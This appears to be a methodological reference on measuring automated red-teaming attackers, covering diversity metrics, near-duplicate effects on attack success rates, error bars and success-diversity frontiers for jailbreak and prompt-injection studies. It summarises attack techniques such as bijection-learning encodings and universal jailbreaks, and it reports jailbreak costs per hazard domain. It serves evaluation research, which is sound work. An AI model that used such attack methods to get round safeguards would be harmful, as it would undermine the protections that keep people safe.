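Some entries on the list of 397 describe the request, so part of CoFiBreak's lead might come from succeeding on a wider range of intents. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the ratio was the highest of the three on Gemini, where the two attackers succeeded on almost the same share of intents. The number of strategies per conversation doesn't explain much either, since CoFiBreak's conversations contained only 15% more strategies than SEMA's on average. Most of the difference must come from CoFiBreak using different strategies in different conversations.

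The comparison with single-message attackers is less fair. Song and colleagues label every message and combine the labels, so a five-message conversation has more chances to show a strategy than a single prompt does, even when both attackers have the same number of successes.

CoFiBreak's training reward used a list of only seven broad strategies, separate from the list the researchers used to count strategies. This makes the result more convincing than a high score on the training list would have been. Still, averaging over 80 orderings only reduces the effect of order within one fixed collection of attacks. It doesn't show how much the ratios would vary if the researchers retrained both attackers, which could matter given how much Tava's three training runs differed.

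### When attacks combine techniques

An attacker that puts many techniques into every attack can look diverse in a small sample. Suppose one attacker always sends the same attack, which combines five techniques, and another uses one new technique each time. After one success each, the first attacker has used five distinct techniques and the second has used one. They are tied after five successes each, and after eight the second has used eight techniques while the first has still used only five.

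The attackers in *AutoPI* show the same pattern. On AgentDojo, successful injections that AutoPI generated by trying every sub-technique carry an average of 2.1 sub-technique labels, compared with 5 to 6 for the other attackers. The average number of techniques depends on the sample size as follows:

| Number of successes | AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
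| 98 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| All | 31 | 22 |

PIMiner shows the most techniques in a sample of eight successes, but AutoPI shows the most in samples of 60 or more. Comparing attackers at a single sample size would therefore be misleading, especially at the small sizes available when a target is hard to attack. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes, and PIMiner showed almost twice as many techniques as AutoPI in a sample of eight (16.9 against 8.8).

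For its measure of how much two successful attacks differ in technique, *AutoPI* uses the Jaccard distance between their sets of techniques, A and B:

J(A, B) = 1 − (number of techniques in both) / (number of techniques in at least one)

If one attack uses role-play and authority, and another uses role-play and translation, they share one of three techniques, so their distance is 2/3. On AgentDojo, the average distance between two successes was 0.75 for AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority, which helps explain its low average.

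The average Jaccard distance doesn't tend to grow with the number of successes, but it favours attacks with few techniques, as *AutoPI* acknowledges. Suppose two attackers choose at random from the same ten techniques. The average distance is 0.90 if an attacker uses one technique per attack, but only 0.65 if it uses five, because sets of five often overlap. Each attacker uses all ten techniques equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how many they combine. In small samples, counts favour attacks with many techniques, so it is useful to report both the count and the average distance, along with the average number of labels per attack.

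### One taxonomy for attacking and scoring

AutoPI generates its injections by going through the PIAtlas taxonomy, and the paper then uses PIAtlas to measure their diversity. The two researchers who developed AutoPI also wrote PIAtlas. This risks circularity, because a method that tries every item on a list will tend to score well on a count of items from that list.

To reduce this risk, the researchers used the same models to label all attackers' injections and gave them only the text, without saying which attacker wrote it or which sub-technique it was meant to use. Of the successful injections from AutoPI's sweep through the taxonomy, only 73% used the intended sub-technique, 78% the intended technique and 85% the intended class. Counting intended techniques would therefore have credited AutoPI with techniques that its injections didn't contain. Filing attacks under their intended cells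 in a harm grid has the same weakness.

*AutoPI* describes two further checks. One compares it with PIMiner at 98 successes, where its lead shrinks from 31 techniques against 22 to 22.9 against 20.4. This removes the effect of sample size but not the circularity, because the comparison still counts techniques from PIAtlas.

The other check uses embeddings and no taxonomy. The researchers replaced each injection's goal with placeholders, which should keep the topic from dominating, and calculated the mean pairwise distance and Vendi score at the same sample sizes:

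| Sample and encoder | AutoPI: distance / Vendi score | PIMiner: distance / Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 98 successes from all scenarios, main encoder | 0.47 / 9.7 | 0.45 / 9.7 |
| 98 successes from all scenarios, second encoder | 0.48–0.50 / 10.6–11.8 | 0.53 / 13.9 |
| 132 successes on scenarios where the fixed injection fails, main encoder | 0.52 / 14.9 | 0.44 / 10.1 |

On all scenarios, the two attackers are about equal with one encoder, and PIMiner is ahead with the other. The PIAtlas researchers had already used the main encoder, with an instruction to represent rhetorical strategy, so it is not entirely independent of the taxonomy.

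AutoPI ranks first with both encoders when the sample excludes scenarios that a fixed injection from the benchmark can break. AutoPI always tries this injection first and stops if it works, so about a quarter of its successes are copies of one template. Excluding these copies better measures the variety AutoPI can generate, while including them better measures the variety of the set it delivers.

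The embedding check supports the claim that AutoPI's own injections are varied, but it doesn't confirm how many more techniques AutoPI uses than other attackers. A more direct check would be to relabel every attacker's successful attacks using a list of techniques that wasn't used to write them, as Song and colleagues did. *AutoPI* leaves other taxonomies to future work.

### Labelling errors and agreement

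Both papers used language models as labellers. For each message, Song and colleagues retrieved the 20 of their 397 entries with the most similar embeddings, and GPT-4o-mini then chose the ones that applied. It could choose several but had to support each with a quotation of at least 15 characters. The quotation shows that the labeller relied on something in the text, but the label may still be wrong. The labeller also can't choose a strategy outside the 20, which may leave out some that apply because embeddings mostly record topic.

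*AutoPI* had Claude Opus 5.5 label every text three times and counted a label if it appeared in at least two of the three labellings. Agreement between labellings was 0.84 for sub-techniques, 0.90 for techniques and 0.96 for classes, where 1 means identical sets of labels. Finer categories could make attackers look more diverse, but their labels were less reliable.

The three labellings came from the same model with the same instructions, so their agreement shows consistency, not accuracy. To estimate accuracy, the researchers labelled 64 texts in a pilot at three levels of reasoning effort. One of the two researchers then settled the 120 disagreements without seeing which level had given which label. Measured against the resulting reference, 89% of the sub-technique labels from a single call were correct, and the call found 87% of the sub-technique labels in the reference. If the reference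 accepted labels without review when all three levels agreed, it would miss any mistakes the levels shared, and the real error rate would be higher.

Wrong labels inflate a count of strategies just as they inflate cell coverage, and a longer list of strategies increases the inflation. Suppose an attacker has 300 successes that all use one technique, and one in ten also receives a wrong label, chosen at random from the rest of the list. On a list of 34, the count would rise from 1 to about 21. On a list of 397, it would rise to about 30, because almost every wrong label would be a new one. Requiring at least two successes per strategy would leave about one false strategy on the long list and about eight on the short one. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, which would reduce the inflation. Wrong labels can also distort estimators such as Chao1, which use the number of types observed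 only once or twice to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

Missing labels are also a problem, particularly if they affect some attackers more than others. Claude's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls in *AutoPI*, which excluded texts left with fewer than two labellings. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B, this exclusion removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, but at most three scenarios for any other attacker. PIMiner's total of 22 techniques might therefore be slightly too low.

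Individual labels affect the counts most when successes are rare. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, each attacker broke only four to six scenarios, so *AutoPI* counted a label only if all three labellings agreed. All four of AutoDojo's successes used the same text. The labellings agreed on its technique but not its sub-technique, so AutoDojo was credited with one technique and no sub-techniques. *AutoPI* reports 25% to 400% higher class coverage than the other adaptive attackers on this target, based on five classes against their four, two and one. Four of AutoPI's six successes used the benchmark's fixed injection, which covers three classes, so the other two classes depend on two injections.

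## How near-duplicates distort attack success rates

An attacker's pooled ASR is a fair estimate of how often more attempts of the same kind would succeed, even when many of the attempts are near-duplicates. If 120 of 200 attempts succeed, the pooled ASR is 60%, but that figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses the target has. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) warns that a high ASR can hide a lack of diversity and lead readers to overestimate vulnerability. This warning applies to the range of attacks that work, but not to the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

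### One template, 100 successes

Suppose 110 of the 200 attempts use one template, and 100 of those succeed. The other 90 attempts form 30 families of three, where a family is a group of near-duplicates under a stated rule, such as a similarity threshold. One attempt succeeds in each of 20 families, and none succeed in the other 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ASR | 120 / 200 | 60% |
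| ASR averaged over families | (100/110 + 20 × 1/3) / 31 | 24% |
| Families with at least one success | 21 / 31 | 68% |
| Effective number of successful families, entropy form | e^0.95 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of successful families, squared form | 1 / 0.696 | 1.4 |

The family average is the ASR the attacker would get if it divided its attempts equally among the 31 families. The pooled ASR weights each family by how often the attacker used it. Sending the template another 110 times with the same success rate would raise the pooled ASR to 71%, but would not change the family average or the number of families broken. Without the template, the pooled ASR would be 22%.

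This matters when a developer checks whether a repair worked. If the developer blocks the template and reruns the same 200 attacks, the ASR falls from 60% to 10%, which looks like a sixfold improvement, but the number of families that break the target falls only from 21 to 20. Similarly, if the judge wrongly counted all 100 of the template's attacks as successes, the true ASR would be 10%, while the family average would fall only from 24% to 22%.

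The family measures also have weaknesses, because they depend on how a family is defined and because each small family's rate is based on only three attempts. An attack with a 20% success rate has about a 50% chance of failing three times in a row, so the target may well be vulnerable to some of the ten families that never succeeded.

Duplicates can also lower the pooled ASR. If the template had failed all 110 times, the ASR would have been 10%, even though 20 of the other 30 families worked. But attackers tend to copy what works. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied participants who received prompt-injection attacks and could then use them. After adjusting for the attack's text, popularity and other factors, it found that participants were 7.3 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had succeeded than one that had failed.

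The study also looked at near-misses, attacks that the scoring did not count as successes even though almost all the replies in a validation sample seemed to grant at least partial access. Participants reused these attacks no more often than they reused ordinary failures, so reuse depended on the score rather than on how successful the reply looked. An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts would presumably also copy attacks that the judge had wrongly scored as successes.

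Raw counts of successful or malicious items have the same problem in a simpler form, because every copy adds one to the total. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collected 8,414 records of malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Only 7,562 were distinct, and one appeared 54 times. Normalising the text slightly before comparing records removed just 23 more. The remaining records aren't necessarily independent attacks. *MaliciousSkillBench* tracks shared structure separately and warns that its duplicate counts don't show which attacks have a common origin.

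### Duplicates waste tries in ASR@k

Further successes on the same intent don't raise ASR@k, so near-duplicates lower it relative to what k different attacks could have achieved.

Suppose each family has a 30% chance of working on a given intent, and its members always succeed or fail together. The attacker gets ten tries per intent:

| How the attacker spends ten tries | ASR per attempt | ASR@10 |
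|---|---|---|
| Ten families, one try each | 30% | 97% |
| Two families, five tries each | 30% | 51% |
| One family, ten tries | 30% | 30% |

A low ASR@10 can therefore mean that the target is robust or that the attacker kept trying nearly the same attack. The ASR per attempt doesn't distinguish these cases, since it is 30% in every row.

Repeating an attack can still help, because most targets answer with some randomness and a second try may succeed where the first failed. How much it helps depends on how the chance of success varies across intents. If attacks always succeed on a fifth of the intents and never on the rest, the ASR per attempt and ASR@49 are both 20%. If every intent has a 20% chance on each independent try, the ASR per attempt is still 20%, but ASR@49 is almost 100%.

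Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 answers per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings), while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which was enough to make at least one success in 49 tries likely. ASR@k can thus rise without the attacker finding a new way to attack.

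### Error bars with fewer independent attempts

Near-duplicates also make a success rate look more precise than it is. The usual standard error of a success rate p from n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. If 60% of 200 attempts succeed, the margin is about 7 percentage points. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but near-duplicates tend to succeed or fail together.

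Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for groups of equal size:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of observations per group, and ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, knowing an attack's family doesn't help predict whether it works. If ρ is 1, all attacks in a family have the same outcome.

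Suppose the 200 attempts consist of 20 families of ten, with a within-family correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, so the 200 attempts carry as much information as 200 / 8.2, or about 24, independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √8.2, from about 7 to about 19 points. A measured ASR of 60% could then plausibly reflect a true rate from 41% to 79%.

Families are rarely the same size, and the correlation is usually unknown. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which can be calculated directly from the results:

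SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall success rate, and each s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different attempts in the same family. A pair increases the error if both attempts succeed or both fail, and reduces it if only one succeeds.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three ordinary question-and-answer tests:

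| Test | What the questions in a group share | Clustered error / simple error | Reduction in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | The same passage of text | 3.05 | 9.3 times |
| MGSM | The same question in different languages | 1.88 | 3.5 times |
| RACE-H | The same passage of text | 1.10 | 1.2 times |

The last column is the square of the ratio before it. DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but the correction is large for one and tiny for the other. The size of an attack set's families is therefore not enough to estimate its correction. MGSM is perhaps the closest match to near-duplicate attacks, since each of its groups contains translations of a single question.

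For the attack set with one dominant template, the clustered standard error is 17 points, compared with 3.5 for the simple standard error. The template accounts for about 96% of the clustered variance. An interval that depends so heavily on one family isn't reliable, but it does reflect that the ASR would have been very different if the attacker hadn't found the template.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are too few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. The 19-point margin in the example was calculated from a known correlation, but a researcher who had to estimate the correlation from 20 families would probably get too narrow a margin.

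Whether to cluster by family depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know how often a fixed list of templates succeeds, the only uncertainty comes from the repeated tries, because the list includes every template of interest. If the claim is about what the attacker would do in another run, the families matter because another run might find different ones. Tava's three training runs ended with very different mixes of strategies, so the run may be the right unit for claims about a training method, which would leave a very small sample of three.

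Attempts on the same intent also form groups. When a question has repeated answers, Miller recommends averaging them first and then calculating the error across questions. In the small table at the start of this reference, four intents had success rates of 100%, 20%, 0% and 0%, giving an ASR of 30%. The standard error is 10 points if the 20 attempts are treated as independent, but 24 points if it is calculated from the four rates. If a template recurs across intents, the attempts that share it are also correlated, and averaging by intent doesn't remove that correlation.

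Duplicates also weaken the evidence from failed attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates, 1% and 0.5%. If 520 approximately independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 in favour of the lower rate. If the 520 prompts were instead 52 attacks in ten copies each, and the copies always behaved alike, the same formula would give a factor of only 1.3.

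### When two success rates are comparable

Readers often care less about a single ASR than about which of two is higher. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, and give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the probabilities would support the claim being made. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its probability.

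They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would be unfair no matter how many patients took part. To avoid the equivalent mistake, they recommend stating a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources.

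Near-duplicates can make the first condition fail. The pooled ASR estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds when the attacker chooses the mix of attacks. If two attackers have pooled ASRs of 60% and 40%, the first succeeds on a larger share of its attempts, but it may not find more weaknesses. Collecting ten thousand more attempts from each wouldn't help, because the pooled ASR doesn't measure how many weaknesses an attacker finds.

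Near-duplicates also distort comparisons between targets, even if both receive the same attacks, because copies of an attack that works equally well on both targets make them look more alike. Suppose the dominant template succeeds 100 times out of 110 on each of two targets, and the other 90 attacks succeed 20 times on the first and 60 times on the second. The pooled ASRs are 60% and 80%. Without the template they are 22% and 67%, so the second target is three times as vulnerable to the other attacks.

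Kaur makes a related argument about individual attack procedures. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a failure strongly suggests that the model is safe. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both has the same ASR against unsafe models, but its result provides no evidence of whether a model is safe.

A measured ASR can be invalid because of the requests or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a large published comparison. The comparison had reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only one of the ten prompts asked for something that clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and the other two were fine to answer.

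A judge can also be less accurate for some attacks than for others. For example, attacks that end in meaningless strings may make the target give confused answers that judges mistake for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and jailbreak method. When duplicates are common, checking a few answers from every large family would take little extra work.

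If two targets receive the same attacks, researchers can reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their success rates by comparing the outcomes attack by attack. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r), where r is the correlation between the targets' scores. In the example with 20 families, each target's clustered standard error is about 10 points. The 95% margin on the difference is about 27 points if r is 0 and 19 points if r is 0.5. Researchers still need to account for families when they pair the outcomes.

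### The redundancy factor in the AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) corrects for near-duplicates when estimating the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. The researchers, led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, combined 67 building blocks, such as personas and encodings, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed by an expert. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains.

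The correction starts with the overlap ρ between two attacks, which is the Jaccard similarity of their sets of building blocks. Timm and colleagues leave out blocks that all the attacks share.

Each attack v also gets a weight w, the estimated probability that it would pass both a quick screening and a longer confirmation test. Attacks that fail have weights near zero and hardly affect the result. The weights and overlaps give two effective sample sizes:

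N(ind) = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵥ²

N(eff) = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ, summed over all u and v

N(ind) is the squared form of the effective number and ignores similarity between attacks. N(eff) also discounts attacks that resemble each other. The redundancy factor is N(ind) / N(eff).

Four successful attacks with equal weights have an N(ind) of 4. If they share no building blocks, N(eff) is also 4 and the factor is 1. If they all use the same blocks, N(eff) is 1 and the factor is 4. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, N(eff) is 16 / 10 = 1.6 and the factor is 2.5. For m attacks with equal weights and the same overlap ρ between every pair, the factor is 1 + ρ(m − 1). This is the formula for the design effect, with overlap in building blocks in place of correlation in outcomes.

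Timm and colleagues multiply their cost estimate by this factor. They don't publish the factors themselves, only the costs that include them:

| Target | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

No attack was universal in the biological domain for either model, or in any domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For these cases, the estimate is a lower bound of $14,200.

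The project's headline costs use a simpler method. They divide total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so every near-duplicate counts in full. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts Grok 4.5's cost in the cyber domain at $24 and calls cyber its weakest domain. But in the table above, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains. This may be because many of its cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, but the two methods also differ in other ways, including how they account for testing costs. Publishing the redundancy factors would show whether near-copies explain the difference.

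It is also doubtful whether the factor belongs in a cost estimate. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first that works. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, this attacker needs 91 tries on average, whether the ten are near-copies or completely different from each other. Similarity matters if the attacker has a different pool of candidates, because a pool without the one idea behind the near-copies might contain no working attacks. So the factor seems better suited to measuring how much a result depends on one idea than to multiplying the expected cost.

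Correcting raw jailbreak counts for near-duplicates is useful. Random combination produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a smaller set built by an expert produced 385 and 231, respectively. But the expert reused a small group of effective building blocks. The expert's success rates also followed nearly the same pattern across models and domains as those of the random attacks (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

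The 385 successes must still include at least 18 different strategies, because the expert set's 500 attacks are split evenly among 23 core strategies, or about 22 each. A success count from an unrestricted attacker doesn't guarantee this variety, since every success could use the same strategy.

### Best, average and combined success

Near-duplicates don't always have similar success rates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much the rate varies among versions of the same attack, and proposed two figures to report alongside it. The variant sensitivity measure compares the best version with the average:

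Variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all versions do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union coverage is the share of intents that at least one version breaks.

They tested two attacks on 100 intents from HarmBench. For PAIR, they combined three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. For bijection learning, which teaches the target model a letter code and then sends the request in that code, they varied the strength of the code and the number of teaching examples.

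| Attack and target | Versions | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

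Maple and colleagues conclude that a single attack success rate can mislead. The best version's rate overstates how well a typical version works and understates how many intents an attacker could break by trying every version.

Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which versions the researcher includes. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, all the versions with a success rate above 30% use the same code setting, which by the paper's definition leaves all 26 letters unchanged. The most successful versions therefore don't disguise the request. Counting only the six versions with this setting, which average 66%, would lower the sensitivity from 0.803 to 0.19, so most of the measured sensitivity comes from including codes that rarely work on this target.

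Union coverage has a different problem. It is ASR@k with one try per version, so comparing it with the best version's ASR means comparing several tries with one. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that different versions break different intents, but repeated tries with a single version might produce a similar gap. A rough check is to calculate the union that the three PAIR templates would have if their successes were independent of each other:

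| Target and number of rounds | Best template | Actual union | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, two | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, three | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, two | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three | 75% | 93% | 96% |

If the templates specialised in different intents, their actual union should be larger than the union expected if they succeeded independently, but it is slightly smaller every time. The templates may still differ in ways that don't show up in these totals, but three tries with similar attacks would also be expected to produce these results. Running the best template three times and comparing the union of those runs with the union of the three templates would show whether the variety adds anything. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a similar baseline of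 repeated sampling for any new jailbreak scored on ASR@k.

### Whether to remove duplicates

One response is to delete near-duplicates before calculating the ASR, but the result depends on which member of each family remains. In the example with 31 families, keeping a successful member where one exists gives an ASR of 68%, while keeping a random member gives 24% on average.

A more serious objection is that the duplicates contain information about how reliable an attack is. The dominant template worked 100 times out of 110, which puts its true success rate between about 84% and 95%. If a researcher keeps only one success, the interval runs from about 21% to 100%, which is too wide to tell whether the attack is reliable or succeeded by chance.

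Reliability matters because someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one attack that works. FAR.AI's announcement describes a universal jailbreak as a "reusable key", as opposed to a lucky one-off. Timm and colleagues could identify such attacks only by repeating each candidate, first on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and finally on the full set of 72. Deleting these repeats would have removed the evidence that an attack was reliable.

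Maple and colleagues address a similar objection, that the best version's ASR is the right figure because it represents what an attacker can do. They accept that this figure is meaningful and propose reporting the others alongside it. That seems right for duplicates too, since reliability and breadth are separate properties and one attacker may not lead on both. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested models at breaking into a computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The study recommends Gemini Flash-Lite for confirming a known weakness and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many routes as possible.

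Reporting both for an attack set takes little space. In the example, it would be enough to state that one template succeeded in 100 of 110 attempts and that 30 other families succeeded in 20 of 90, with one success in each of 20 families. A reader can calculate the pooled ASR, the family average and the effective number of successful families from these counts, but can't recover any of the counts from "60%".

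## Reporting diversity and success together

Papers that propose a new attacker usually compare it with older ones on both success and diversity. Each attacker is then a point on a chart with success on one axis and diversity on the other. One attacker dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The diversity–success frontier consists of the attackers, or settings of one attacker, that no other dominates.

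Suppose attacker A has an ASR of 60% and a diversity score of 0.3, B has 40% and 0.5, and C has 35% and 0.4. B dominates C, so only A and B are on the frontier. The frontier doesn't rank A against B, because their ranking depends on how much success a developer would give up for more diversity.

### An early frontier

In 2022, Perez and colleagues drew a chart like this for a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The models are long outdated, but the results still show how much a frontier depends on what goes into it. Success is the share of questions whose replies the judge considered offensive. The large attacker was Gopher, and the small one was a version with 7 billion parameters.

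| Source of the questions | Success | Self-BLEU | Unique 3-grams | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large attacker, untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| Large, shown earlier questions | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 9.08 |
| Large, fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
| Large, reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| Large, reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
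| Large, reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| Small attacker, untrained | 4.3% | 32.5 | 79.3% | 9.42 |
| Small, examples barely favour past successes | 5.4% | 33.1 | 78.3% | 9.38 |
| Small, examples strongly favour past successes | 13.4% | 33.7 | 79.1% | 9.40 |
| Paid human writers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

For the large attacker, every gain in success comes with more repetitive wording. For example, weakening the penalty for straying from the original language model raises success but reduces variety. All six versions are on the large attacker's own frontier by every diversity score in the table, so the frontier alone is no basis for choosing among them.

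The human-written questions dominate some of these versions, but how many depends on the diversity score. By self-BLEU, they dominate only the fine-tuned attacker. By unique 3-grams, they also dominate the attacker that was shown earlier questions. By entropy, they are more varied than anything the large attacker wrote, so they dominate the untrained version too. The scores all put one model's methods in the same order, but the rank of the human-written questions among them changes with the score.

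The small attacker's most successful version dominates the human questions and the first three versions of the large attacker on all the scores in the table. The large attacker with the strong penalty stays on the frontier only because its success rate is half a percentage point higher. Its questions are less diverse, with a self-BLEU 18 points higher, though differences in question length might explain part of that gap.

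The small attacker is also an exception to the trade-off. As its examples favoured past successes more strongly, its success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4% while self-BLEU barely moved. But the share of its own questions that the judge considered offensive also rose, from 6.8% to 36.1%, about the same as for the human writers. That matters to a developer who wants to know which innocent questions draw offensive replies, and none of the diversity scores measures it. Perez and colleagues used colour to show this third quantity on their chart.

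### One point per method

Most later papers also report only one diversity and success point per method. Beutel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and tested them on 654 harmful goals, with ten attacks per goal. They judged success with OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier of harmful text. The results are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained attacker. Style diversity is embedding distance after removing the directions that encode the goals.

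| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven, based on Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific rewards | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus a reward for overall diversity | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus a reward for style diversity | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

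The last attacker is on the frontier if the vertical axis is style diversity, but the attacker above it dominates it if the axis is overall diversity. The curiosity-driven attacker is off the frontier either way. However, its average success of 69% has a margin of 42 points, so another three runs could give it a very different position, and a chart without error bars would not show this uncertainty.

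In a second experiment, on prompt injection, it is not even clear whether there is a trade-off between success and diversity. Success rose from 2% for the untrained attacker to 42% for the best trained one, while overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. Style diversity fell more, from 0.78 to 0.50.

The ten attackers that Song and colleagues compared are another example. The following frontiers all use ASR@10 on AdvBench, and each diversity score covers the same attacks throughout:

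| Target | Diversity score | Attackers on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Across intents, intent erased | CoFiBreak |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Within intents, intent erased | CoFiBreak, TROJail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Across intents, not erased | CoFiBreak, X-Teaming, Crescendo |
| GPT-5-mini | Across intents, intent erased | CoFiBreak, SEMA |

CoFiBreak is on every frontier, so the claim that it combines success and diversity well doesn't depend on a single score, though the choice of score does affect whether it dominates all the other attacks. On GPT-5-mini, SEMA breaks 26.9% of the intents and CoFiBreak 20.0%, so a reader who cares about that target has to choose between them.

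### Curves over the judge's threshold

Many judges give a score between 0 and 1, and researchers count an attack as successful if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Hong and colleagues plotted the share of attacks that drew a response scoring above each threshold, and next to that the diversity of those attacks, so they didn't have to choose a single threshold. Each method has a line for success and a line for diversity, with bands showing the uncertainty over three training runs.

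This form shows whether a ranking depends on the cutoff. It also exposes methods whose diversity comes mainly from attacks that hardly work, because fewer of their attacks remain as the threshold rises. However, the right-hand end of a diversity line may be based on very few attacks, so readers need to interpret it together with the success line.

A higher classifier-score threshold doesn't necessarily select more harmful responses. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *DiveR-CT* that these scores often express the classifier's confidence rather than the degree of harm. They see little reason to prefer an attack that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, and people might even judge the lower-scoring one more harmful.

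Hong and colleagues also used their curves to test an indirect way to get varied attacks: rewarding the attacker when the target's responses are varied. In the first task, the attacker added a few words to a truncated film review, and the target, GPT-2, continued the text. The reward for varied responses left success about the same, but the attacks were much less diverse than those of the curiosity-driven attacker, both in wording and in embedding distance. They explain that the attacker may get varied responses from attacks it has already tried many times. A paper should therefore not present diverse responses as evidence of diverse attacks.

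Their attack sets contain everything an attacker wrote during training, including its early attempts. Such a set can look more varied than a sample from the finished attacker, which may have settled on a few patterns. Including every attack is sensible if the developer will use them all, but the set doesn't show what the finished attacker would write next.

### Diversity at equal success

If one method has higher success and another has higher diversity, a reader can't tell whether the second is better or has traded success for diversity. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the methods until their success rates were about equal, then compared their diversity.

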